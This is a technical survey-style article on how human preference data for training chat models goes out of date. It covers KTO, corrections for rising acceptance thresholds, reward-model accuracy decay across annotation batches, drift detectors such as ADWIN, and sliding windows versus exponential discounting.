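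P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_A) + e^(β_B))

Scores of 1 and 2 give a probability of 9%, while scores of 0 and 1 give 21%. The gap between the models is the same, but adding a constant to both scores now changes the prediction. This makes the scores more informative, since a high score means that voters rarely reject the model's answers. But if voters become stricter, the formula can fit the extra rejections only by lowering the scores of models that have not changed. A natural remedy would be to let the imaginary competitor's score rise over time.

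### Training on single answers

Some methods train a language model directly on judgments of single answers, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each answer in the training data has the label "desirable" or "undesirable". Training raises the total of these values:

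- λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer
- λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the model in training is to write the answer than the starting model was. The weights λ_D and λ_U set the importance of the two kinds of label, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting version. Despite its name, z₀ is not the users' acceptance threshold, so stricter standards don't raise it and affect KTO only through the labels.

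Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with the reference point fixed, a shift that affects the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally leaves the comparisons unchanged but alters the values. For example, with β = 1 and z₀ = 0, two answers to the same prompt with rewards of 1 and 2 have values of 0.73 and 0.88 as desirable answers. Lowering both rewards by 2 reduces those values to 0.27 and 0.50, but the Bradley-Terry probability that the second answer is preferred stays at 0.73.

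When old and new labels for the same answer conflict, the majority wins. If a share p of the labels are thumbs-up and λ_D = λ_U = 1, the total value per label is

p · σ(u) + (1 − p) · σ(−u) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · σ(u), where u = β(r − z₀)

This rises with u whenever p is above one half. So if an answer has four thumbs-up from 2023 and one thumbs-down from 2026, KTO makes it more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that an answer has almost no influence once its reward is very high or very low. They see this as a possible advantage because a label that contradicts a strongly learned pattern may be a mistake, but after standards change, such a label may be one of the few correct ones.

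The weights λ_D and λ_U can offset part of a rising threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the desirable labels together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones. At a ratio of 1, KTO favours an answer if its share of thumbs-up is above the average for the dataset. If approval falls from 70% to 50% for one answer and from 60% to 40% on average, the answer stays above average, so KTO still favours it.

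This helps only if the labels come from one period. Suppose answers from 2023 got 80% approval when standards were low, and better answers from 2026 got 60% when standards were higher. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, average approval is 70%, and KTO steers the model towards the older, worse answers. Comparisons avoid this problem because each judge sees both answers at once. This example follows from the formula; the KTO experiments did not compare labels of different ages.

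Relative labels run the same risk if developers treat them as absolute. To use comparison data with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues marked each winning answer as desirable and each losing answer as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. They also trained models to imitate some of the winning answers before preference training. An answer that won in 2023 may still be better than the one it beat but no longer be good enough to imitate. To use scores this way, a developer has to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as desirable. With a cut-off of 3.5, an answer that scored 4 in 2023 counts as desirable even if a stricter judge would now give it a 3.

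### Correcting for a higher threshold

If all judgments become harsher together, a developer can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the others. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much more often voters rejected both answers in each month, using only frozen pairs that didn't include that model. They then subtracted these monthly estimates from the votes on the model's own pairs.

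Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. A company that tracked only one of these models could easily have concluded that it was getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant change among 18 models.

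The correction removes anything that affects all pairs equally in a given month, such as a higher threshold, a new group of voters, a change to the website or generally harder prompts. Its success therefore doesn't show that standards caused the rise, only that most of the rise was common to all the models, which is what matters for comparing them over time.

How well the correction works depends on how uniform the change is. Rejections rose by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third, so one correction suits both. But they rose by 1.53 points a month for English prompts and 3.75 for Korean ones. Month effects estimated mostly from English votes would therefore correct too little for a model with many Korean users, and those users would need separate reference votes.

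The correction also can't fix individual labels. If rejections of the reference models have risen by 10 percentage points, about one in ten votes on those models would now be different, but we can't tell which ones from the month effect.

Changes in attribute weights are harder to correct. Suppose voters turn against long answers, so that rejections rise by six points for pairs of wordy models and fall by six points for pairs of brief ones. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average month effect is zero and the correction changes nothing. Even if the average isn't zero, subtracting the same number from every vote can't lower some answers and raise others, or reverse an old comparison. Correcting the weights would require recent judgments of answers that differ in those attributes, ideally using saved prompts and answers that judges have compared before.

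Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluation sites ask two questions about every comparison: which answer is better, and whether each is acceptable. The first question would keep the comparisons that rejections now remove, and the second would measure the threshold directly. They also warn that "not all drift should be removed". A developer who wants to know whether an update made an assistant worse should subtract the change in standards. But a measure of user satisfaction should fall if users now need more from an assistant that hasn't changed. Training usually aims to satisfy current users, so the month effects would be more useful for adjusting old approval rates to today's standard than for removing the change from recent ones.

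## How fast do reward models lose accuracy on later judgments?

Reward models can lose much of their accuracy within weeks, but nobody appears to have published a half-life for preference data. The closest evidence comes from Meta, where reward models agreed with annotators on 61 to 74% of pairs from the newest batch in their training data but only 50 to 62% of pairs from later batches (guessing would score 50%). New prompts and answers probably caused most of this loss, because adding newer labels did not make the models worse at predicting the old ones.

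### How to measure the loss

A developer can measure the loss by training a reward model on the data up to each date and testing each model on unseen pairs from every period. The loss is the gap in accuracy, on the same pairs, between a model trained on old data and one trained on current data. Tracking a single model's accuracy across periods can misstate the loss, because later judgments may be harder to predict for other reasons, for example if the two answers in a pair have become closer in quality.

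An accuracy gap doesn't tell the developer how much the old data are still worth. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020), in *Time and the Value of Data*, express this as the amount of current data that would do the same job. They train a model on n old examples and record its loss on current data. They also train models on increasing amounts of current data, which gives a learning curve, the expected loss for each amount. From the curve they read off n′, the amount of current data that gives the same loss as the old data. The effectiveness of the old data is

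E = n′ / n

and the half-life is the age at which E falls to one half. For example, suppose a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs from 2023 predicts judgments from 2026 as well as one trained on 50,000 pairs from 2026. The old pairs are then worth half their number in new ones, so their half-life is three years.

The half-life also depends on the size of the dataset. Valavi and colleagues prove that once the data distribution has changed, even an unlimited supply of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data, because more old examples reduce random error but not the error caused by the change.

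In an invented example, a developer wants to estimate how often users prefer the longer of two answers. The true share is now 60%, but it was 64% when the developer collected the old labels. An estimate from n old labels has an expected squared error of

0.04² + (0.64 × 0.36) / n

The first term comes from the change in taste and the second from random error. An estimate from m current labels has only random error, (0.60 × 0.40) / m. Setting the two errors equal gives the value of the old labels:

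| Number of old labels | Worth in current labels | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 131 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 148 | 1.5% |
| Unlimited | 150 | 0% |

If taste had moved steadily by four points a year, the half-life would be about 15 months for 100 labels, just under five months for 1,000 and about six weeks for 10,000. A half-life therefore means little unless the size of the dataset is also given. Valavi and colleagues conclude that old data should not be discounted by age alone, as in exponential decay.

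### Reward models at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a chat model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two responses. In static annotation, they read a saved conversation and judged the final responses. In interactive annotation, they chatted with the character and judged two responses at every turn.

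The team trained four Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3.1 70B, one at each of four dates in 2024, using all the data up to that date. They tested each model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the model scored the annotators' choice higher.

| Annotation | Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
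| Static | 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Static | 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Static | 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| Static | 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Interactive | 23 September | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Interactive | 18 October | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| Interactive | 18 November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| Interactive | 29 December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

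On the October batch of static data, the October model scored 72.1% and the September model 57.2%. Chance is 50%, so the September model's margin over chance was about a third of the October model's (7.2 points versus 22.1), although its data were only 25 days older. This ratio was about a quarter for the November batch and a half for the December batch. On interactive data, the September and October models were barely better than guessing on any later batch.

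The old training data may have contributed even less than these fractions suggest. In a separate experiment on user conversations, Nie and colleagues tested a baseline they describe as not trained, presumably on the pairs in that experiment. It agreed with a single annotator's choice 59% of the time. The test pairs were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a reward model may score well above 50% on a new batch without having learned anything useful from the previous one.

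The loss of accuracy did not grow over time. On static data, the September model scored 57.2% on the batch from 25 days later, 55.8% on the batch from 56 days later and 57.5% on the December batch, from 97 days later. If its margin over chance had kept shrinking by two-thirds every 25 days, it would have scored about 50.3% on the December batch. No exponential curve fits this pattern, so the table does not give a half-life. Calculating one would also require learning curves showing how accuracy rises with the amount of data from each batch.

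A sudden drop followed by a plateau fits better with Nie and colleagues' interpretation that each batch has fairly distinct preference patterns. A gradual change in taste would not usually produce this pattern. The drop could also be overstated if the training and test pairs within a batch share conversations or annotators, since this would inflate the model's accuracy on its own batch.

The December column shows some benefit from newer data. The November model scored 61.9% on the static pairs, ahead of the September model's 57.5% and the October model's 55.5%, but it also had more training data. To separate the effects of age and quantity, the team would have to train models on equal numbers of pairs from each batch. In the November column, adding the October data made almost no difference. The table gives no margins of error, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

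The rows for the newest model are more informative about changing standards. After the team added three later batches, accuracy on the September pairs rose from 72.5% to 74.2% for static data and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive data. If annotators had begun to make opposite choices between similar responses, the new labels would probably have reduced accuracy on the old ones. This increase is good evidence against a large reversal, but it doesn't exclude one, since the model may have learned separate preferences for older and newer styles of response.

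Nie and colleagues say the batches are compatible because they chose to keep the annotation guidelines almost constant. This makes the table less informative about users, since annotators who follow fixed instructions may still apply September's standard in December even if users' tastes have changed. The batches also span little more than three months, which is too short for much gradual change.

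### Why later batches are harder

Much else changed between the batches. Meta released eight versions of the chat model between August 2024 and April 2025, and their styles differed. The share of responses with emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 and then fell. Annotators saw responses from a pool of models, including some that a model had rewritten following instructions designed by experts. The conversations came partly from recent traffic, and users could request images from version 9 onwards. The annotators may also have changed.

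In interactive annotation, each response becomes part of the conversation that leads to the next one. A new chat model therefore changes the prompts as well as the answers. Nie and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy fell almost to chance on interactive data.

A reward model's accuracy can drop this much when a different model writes the answers, even if standards stay the same. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and various versions of Llama and Mistral. When they tested it on answers from the model they wanted to improve, it agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time.

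Length explains part of this failure. Kutalev and Markoff balanced their training data so that the better answer was the longer one in half the pairs. On test pairs from the same dataset, the reward model chose correctly for 78% of summaries when the better one was longer and 59% when it was shorter. On summaries from their own model, the figures were 72% and 34%, so the reward model was mostly choosing the longer answer. In eight of the ten types of task, it did no better than guessing when the better answer was shorter. The requests may also have differed between the datasets, so differences in the answers may not account for the whole drop.

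The type of reward model also matters. Meta's table covers models that score each response separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares these with preference models, which read both responses together and predict which one a judge will choose. In the ideal case, a preference model learns the correct probability for each pair, however often that pair appears in the training data. Models that score responses separately learn scores that depend on the mix of pairs in that data, unless the scores can fit every choice.

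Suppose 70% of judges prefer answer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. A reward model trained only on the first two comparisons will score a about 1.69 higher than c and predict that a wins 84% of the time. If a later batch compares a with c, the model will usually be wrong, even though no judge has changed their mind. A preference model trained on all three comparisons could reproduce them, but it would still have to extrapolate to any comparison missing from its data. Nie and colleagues also trained preference models. Testing them on the same four batches would show whether they lose less accuracy than the reward models.

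Training a chat model can itself make the reward model out of date, because the chat model learns to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. This happened at Meta with version 12 of its chat model. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta gave version 12 to a random group of users for a week, average engagement among those who used it was 2.9% lower than in the comparison group. Nie and colleagues now treat it as a warning when a reward model scores a new version's responses higher more than 65% of the time.

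They also tested the effect of old prompts by running reinforcement learning from the same chat model, either on prompts from the latest version's conversations or on prompts from earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% higher engagement among active users. This result is about reinforcement learning prompts rather than preference labels, but it shows that covariate shift alone can make a product worse.

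### How to isolate a change in judgments

Isolating preference drift would require a crossed design, in which old and new answers each receive labels under both the old and the new standard. For data from 2023 and 2026, there are four combinations:

| | Judgments by the 2023 standard | Judgments by the 2026 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers from 2023 | Already in the old dataset | Ask judges again |
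| Prompts and answers from 2026 | Usually impossible to collect | Collect now |

To separate the causes of lost accuracy, a researcher could train a reward model on most of the old pairs with their original labels, then test it on the rest. Suppose it scores 73% against the original labels, 70% when judges relabel the same test pairs in 2026, and 57% on new pairs with new labels. Changed judgments account for 3 points of the loss, and changed prompts and answers account for the other 13. With only the first and last scores, the researcher could easily have blamed all 16 points on changes in users' standards.

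A researcher could train two reward models on the same set of old response pairs, one with the original labels and one with new labels. Testing both on current judgments of new pairs would show how much the original labels reduce accuracy.

A study can measure how far judgments of old answers have drifted, but not whether the drift is equally large on new answers, because nobody can show answers from 2026 to the judges of 2023. The drift could well be larger on new answers, because newer pairs contain more of the close comparisons that a change in taste tends to reverse. If the original annotators followed written guidelines, new annotators could apply those guidelines to new answers, but this would test the effect of changed instructions, not changed tastes.

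The same judges should label the old pairs both times, without seeing their earlier choices. If that is impossible, the researcher should record enough about the judges to match the two groups. Showing the two answers in random order would prevent a habit of favouring one side of the screen from biasing the result.

No published study appears to have used this design on chat answers over months or years. Meta's table compares old pairs under old labels with new pairs under new labels, but has no new labels for old pairs. In some studies, people judged the same pairs again, but usually after only a few days. These studies still show how often people contradict themselves when their standards have had little time to change.

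### How often people disagree with their earlier choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chat assistants to use remembered information about them, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), compared with 34 of 46 (74%) for the rest. With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is wider if participants differ greatly in consistency.

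Disagreement of this kind sets a noise floor for any relabelling study. A simple model of it supposes that people have settled preferences, but each label departs from them with probability e. The chance that two labels agree is then

(1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to e = 0.2. If a share d of the settled preferences reverse between the two sessions, the rate falls to 0.68 − 0.36d. So if people relabelled a dataset after three years and agreed with 60% of their earlier choices, that would imply that about 22% of their preferences had reversed, not 40%. The model ignores ties and treats every comparison as equally noisy, although slight preferences are clearly less stable than strong ones.

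Detecting such a change would take a much larger study. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% agreement from 68%, a researcher would need about 560 independent comparisons after the short interval and 560 after the long one.

Label noise also hides some of a reward model's loss of accuracy. If 20% of labels contradict people's settled preferences (e = 0.2), a reward model that matches 90% of those preferences will agree with only 74% of the labels. If it later matches 60% of the preferences, it will agree with 56% of the labels, so a 30-point loss of accuracy will look like an 18-point loss.

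One remedy is to test only on pairs where several annotators agree. In a separate experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged each pair. Training a reward model on pairs with unanimous labels raised its accuracy on other unanimous pairs from 66.8% to 70.9%. A test that used one randomly chosen label per pair showed no improvement, with accuracy staying at 59.0%. However, unanimous pairs are also the easy ones to judge, so a test limited to them could miss a change in taste that affects only close choices.

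Researchers should measure the noise floor for the same kind of judgment they want to study. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then later rated the same pair again with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on whether they rated form, meaning or overall similarity. People may be much more consistent about whether two answers resemble each other than about which one they prefer.

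The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues comes closer to measuring how a model's accuracy declines for individual people. They trained a small model on each participant's choices in one session, then tracked its errors on later sessions in groups of ten questions. For some participants, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. This increase was statistically significant in three of the four settings tested and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Participants answered the same kind of question throughout, so new subject matter is an unlikely cause. But the study covered only two weeks of choices about kidney patients, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly judgments of chat answers go out of date.

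### Decay in other tasks

Researchers have measured half-lives for other kinds of text data. Valavi and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next word in Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. They trained separate models on different periods and tested them on all the others. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text were as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

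The rate varied greatly by subject. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) fitted an exponential curve to 100-megabyte datasets from subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. The estimated half-life was 8.2 years for Reddit as a whole, 4.6 for politics and 3.0 for world news, but 67 for relationships and more than 100 for history. The last two estimates are far longer than the period the data covers, so they show little more than that these datasets aged very slowly.

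The decline was sometimes uneven. Politics data from October 2012 lost most of its value during 2015 and early 2016, as the American presidential campaign got under way. An average half-life would have overstated the loss before 2015 and understated it afterwards.

Preference data may age at quite different rates from the text used for next-word prediction. Next-word prediction gets worse when people start discussing new names and events, but a preference for accurate answers can persist through such changes. Users could also come to dislike a style of answer while their vocabulary stays the same. The variation between subreddits is still a good reason to measure decay separately for different kinds of request. For example, preferences about coding answers might age faster than preferences about recipes.

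Test results go out of date as well. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated examples. They used each model's score on examples from one year to predict its score on examples from a later year. Older scores produced larger errors. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems, the error in predicting the next month's score was more than twice as large with a twelve-month-old score as with a one-month-old score.

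On more recent examples, two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting citations in scientific papers but better at answering questions about the news. A fixed model's score can therefore rise or fall just because the test examples have changed. The same could happen to a reward model, so Meta's results are easier to interpret down a column than along a row.

Using the most recent score to predict later scores, instead of an average of all past scores, reduced the average error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. To estimate how well a reward model will do next month, a developer should therefore give most weight to its accuracy on the latest judgments. An average over several years of preference data could be badly misleading.

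Thomas and colleagues also studied the age of training data by fine-tuning a language model to identify the underlying causes of software vulnerabilities. Training on examples from only the most recent year made the model 2.6 percentage points more accurate on the following year's cases, on average, than training on the same number of examples drawn from all previous years. This task is closer to reward modelling than next-word prediction is, since the model learns from expert labels. But the experts were classifying faults rather than expressing preferences, and the faults themselves may have changed.

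In another experiment, they trained a separate language model on each year of web text and tested it on every other year. They subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year, so that years with harder text would not distort the comparison. The remaining loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing, and it was larger when the test text came from after the training year than from before it. Meta's reward models, by contrast, lost most of their lead over chance on the next batch and little more after that, which is another reason to suspect differences between batches rather than a steady change in taste.

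## What can methods for changing data do here?

Methods for changing data can help a developer decide how far back to draw training labels, and can alert them when a reward model's accuracy falls. They are much worse at detecting small changes in people's judgments, which requires thousands of labels, and an alert doesn't show what has changed. Most of these methods also need dated labels that arrive steadily and cover the same kinds of prompt over time.

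### Concept drift

Machine learning researchers call a change in the relation between inputs and labels concept drift. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, call this "real" drift to distinguish it from "virtual" drift, or covariate shift. In their example, someone reading property news while looking for a flat finds articles about housing relevant and articles about holiday homes irrelevant. Once the reader has bought a home and wants a holiday, the labels reverse. In preference data, real drift includes preference drift and a change in the pool of judges, since either alters the average label.

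Drift can be sudden, for example if an annotation company rewrites its guidelines overnight. It is gradual if judges alternate between an old and a new standard for a while, and incremental if the standard moves in small steps. It can also recur, for example if students dominate a site during term and leave every summer.

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, trace such changes to a hidden context, a circumstance that affects the labels but is missing from the data. For example, rules for predicting the weather depend on the season. For someone judging chat answers, the hidden context might be the other AI systems they have been using.

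The program FLORA2 learns rules from a window of recent examples. It shrinks the window by a fifth when its accuracy drops or its rules become unwieldy, and otherwise lets the window grow until the rules are stable. In one test, a hidden rule for classifying simple objects changed after every 40 examples. Accuracy fell sharply at each change and soon climbed back towards 100%. A later version, FLORA3, also stored old rules for reuse. In a test that cycled through three rules, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2 once the rules began to repeat, but it sometimes brought back the wrong one.

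These tests had clean labels and large changes. Preference labels are noisy, and the changes that matter may be only a few percentage points.

### Detecting a change

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a detector that monitors a model's error rate. With a reward model, it would work as follows. The reward model predicts which answer a judge will prefer, and the judge's label then shows whether the prediction was right. After i comparisons, p_i is the share of wrong predictions, and its standard deviation is

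s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

The detector stores p_min and s_min, the values at the point where p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. The developer then trains a new model using only the examples since the warning. If errors become less frequent before p_i + s_i reaches the drift level, the detector treats the warning as a false alarm.

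The method worked well after abrupt reversals, cutting a neural network's final error rate from 49% to 2% on one artificial dataset. On a dataset with gradual drift, it cut a decision tree's error rate from 20.5% to 10.9%, but the neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5%. Gama, Medas and colleagues also predicted a day of price movements in an Australian electricity market. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data was wrong 18.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for one trained on the last year of that data and 10.4% for one trained on the examples the detector selected.

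Small changes take far longer to detect. Suppose a reward model has been wrong on 30% of 5,000 comparisons. If its error rate jumps to 40%, the detector will declare drift after roughly 770 more comparisons, assuming errors arrive at exactly these rates. If the error rate rises only to 32%, it will give a warning after about 3,250 more comparisons and declare drift after about 26,400. The detector is slow because p_i averages all results since the start, so the 5,000 earlier results dilute the new ones.

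Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, reduce this dilution by dropping old results. Their detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent numbers, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. It considers the ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN concludes that the underlying average has changed and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing, so the developer doesn't have to guess in advance how fast the data are changing. Gama and colleagues' survey gives the threshold as

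ε = √(ln(4|W|/δ) / (2m))

Here |W| is the number of results in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the two parts, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms (the survey suggests 0.2). With 1,000 results in each part, the averages must differ by 7.3 percentage points. Detecting a difference of two points would take about 17,000 results in each part. The threshold is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which strictly requires half this value of m, raising the number to about 35,000. ADWIN needs so many results because it tests many possible cuts and assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.

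### The cost in labels

A developer who compares just two periods, chosen in advance, can manage with fewer labels. If accuracy is a₁ in the first period and a₂ in the second, the number of comparisons needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 68% takes about 8,400 labelled comparisons in each period. Detecting a fall to 65% takes about 1,370, and a fall to 60% about 350. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

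The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which is optimistic if the same annotators label many of them or if an event affects everyone's votes in a given week. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena, such weekly events reduced precision as much as losing about 85% of the votes would have.

Noisy labels further increase the number of comparisons needed to detect a loss of accuracy, because they make the measured loss smaller. If 20% of labels are wrong, a fall from 70% to 68% is measured as a fall from 62% to 60.8%. Detecting that drop takes about 25,800 comparisons in each period, three times as many as with clean labels.

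Noise can also cause false alarms. Widmer and Kubat found that their earlier programs were unstable with noisy data, because one contradictory example was enough to make them stop using a well-supported rule. Their next version, FLORA4, kept using a rule as long as its accuracy was clearly better than the base rate. Waiting for more evidence before dropping a rule makes a program more stable but slower to respond to a real change.

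Labels can also arrive late. Widmer and Kubat assume that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction, but a developer may wait weeks for annotators to finish a batch. If a preference is moving by one point a month and labels arrive two months late, even the newest label is two points out of date. Late labels can also look like drift. If annotators return the easy comparisons first, accuracy will seem to fall as the hard ones come in. Sorting labels by judgment date doesn't help if the latest period is still missing its hard comparisons, so the developer has to wait until that period is complete.

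Most users don't rate most answers, so some labels never arrive. The survey by Gama and colleagues points out that where feedback is easy to get, there is little need for automatic predictions. Developers build reward models because human judgments are scarce, so a change detector that needs thousands of them each month requires the human labeling that the reward model was meant to avoid.

Even with enough data, a detector can't identify the cause of a change. About 150 comparisons from each batch would be enough to detect the large drop in accuracy of Meta's September reward model on the next static batch. But a detector that monitors errors would react the same way to new prompts and answers as to a change in taste. It can also miss a change in taste if pairs that the reward model now gets right offset its new mistakes.

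### How much history to use

A developer can also skip detection and phase out old data at a steady rate. A sliding window keeps everything up to a certain age and drops the rest. Exponential discounting keeps everything but multiplies each label's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every time step of its age. Both methods reduce the influence of outdated data but increase random error.

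Suppose the share of users who prefer the longer of two answers starts near 50% and moves by one percentage point a month. To estimate this month's share, a developer averages the labels from the last w months. The labels are on average (w − 1)/2 months old, so the estimate is off by that many points. With N comparisons a month, the mean squared error, in squared percentage points, is

((w − 1)/2)² + 2,500/(N · w)

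The first term is the bias from outdated labels, and the second is random error.

| Window | Bias in points | Mean squared error, 1,000 comparisons a month | Mean squared error, 100 comparisons a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| 2 months | 0.5 | **1.5** | 12.8 |
| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.9 | **8.5** |
| 5 months | 2.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 12 months | 5.5 | 30.5 | 32.3 |

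With 1,000 comparisons a month, a two-month window is best, and the typical error is about 1.2 points. With 100 a month, the best window is four months, and the typical error is 2.9 points. If the share doesn't change, the bias disappears and the developer should use all the data.

If the share moves by d points a month, the best window, w, satisfies w²(w − 1) = 5,000/(N · d²), so ten times as many labels shorten it by only about half. A reward model has to learn many preferences, so it has more random error for the same number of labels and will usually need a longer window than this example suggests.

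The pattern fits the advice in *Time and the Value of Data*. Valavi and colleagues describe an "offloading" procedure that removes less relevant data in the hope that the remaining data will be relevant enough to make up for the smaller dataset. They suggest that small firms focus on accumulating data and that firms with a large flow of new data discard old data.

Forgetting old data works faster than detecting drift when the drift is slow. If a preference share moves one percentage point a month and a developer collects 1,000 comparisons a month, the developer would have to compare two successive blocks of about three and a half months each to detect the change. By the end of the second block, the share would have moved almost seven points. An estimate based only on the latest two months of data would have stayed within a point or two of the current share throughout.

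The drawback is that the developer has to guess the rate of drift. With 1,000 comparisons a month and a share that moves by a point a month, a twelve-month window has about 20 times the mean squared error of a two-month window. If the share isn't moving, the two-month window has six times the error of the twelve-month one, although both errors are then small. In this example, choosing too long a window adds more error than choosing too short a one, but the reverse is true when there is little data or little drift.

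### Effective sample size

Discounting reduces the amount of information in a dataset even though every label stays in it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights. With m labels in each time step and a long history, this comes to

m(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

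If γ is 0.9 per month, the effective sample size is 19 months' worth of labels. A developer who has collected 1,000 labels a month for five years has 60,000 labels, but their weighted average is only as precise as an average of about 19,000 equally weighted labels. Another five years of collection would add almost no precision. With γ at 0.6, the effective sample size is 4,000 labels. The time step also matters, because a factor of 0.9 per day reduces the weight of old labels far faster than 0.9 per month.

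The formula measures only random error, not whether the labels are still right. At γ = 0.9, the labels' weighted average age is nine months. If the share moves by a point a month, the estimate will be off by nine points, however many labels the developer collects each month.

When drift is steady, a discount factor of γ is equivalent to a window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) months, because both give the same average age and effective sample size. The two-month window in the example corresponds to a discount factor of one third, and the four-month window to 0.6.

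After a sudden change in preferences, discounting older labels responds sooner than using a sliding window, but takes longer to finish adapting. One month after the change, three-quarters of the labels in a four-month window are still from before it, compared with 60% of the weight under a monthly discount factor of 0.6. After four months, the window contains only new labels, but old ones still have 13% of the discounted weight. Neither method suits preferences that come and go. If students return to a site every autumn, last autumn's labels may be more useful than the summer's, but both methods give the summer's labels more weight.

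Sometimes it is better to model a change than to forget the data from before it. According to Gama and colleagues' survey, the winning team in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings gained from taking time into account. Viewers changed how they used the rating scale as well as what they liked, and a different member of the household might take over an account. The survey cites Yehuda Koren, a member of that team, who argued that windows and weights are often a poor choice for such data because the relationships between ratings matter most. If a viewer starts giving every film half a star less, a model can learn that shift and keep using the old ratings. A developer could treat a rising acceptance threshold the same way, letting it vary with time while keeping the old comparisons at full weight.

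### Limits on tracking

No method can track unlimited change. Widmer and Kubat cite the extreme case of a label that flips at random after every example, so past examples don't help predict future labels. Theorists therefore study how well a learner can do when the total amount of change is limited.

Much of this theory concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the arm that is best at the time. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) limits change with a variation budget V. The largest change in any arm's expected reward from one round to the next, summed over all T rounds, must not exceed V. The same budget allows a slow drift over the whole period or a burst of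 early changes followed by stable rewards.

With this budget, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3), a rate also given in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024). The window example shows where the exponents come from. If change is spread evenly, the expected reward moves by V/T in each round. A window of w rounds then has a bias of about wV/T and a random error of about 1/√w. These are equal when w is (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then (V/T)^(1/3). Over T rounds, the errors add up to about V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

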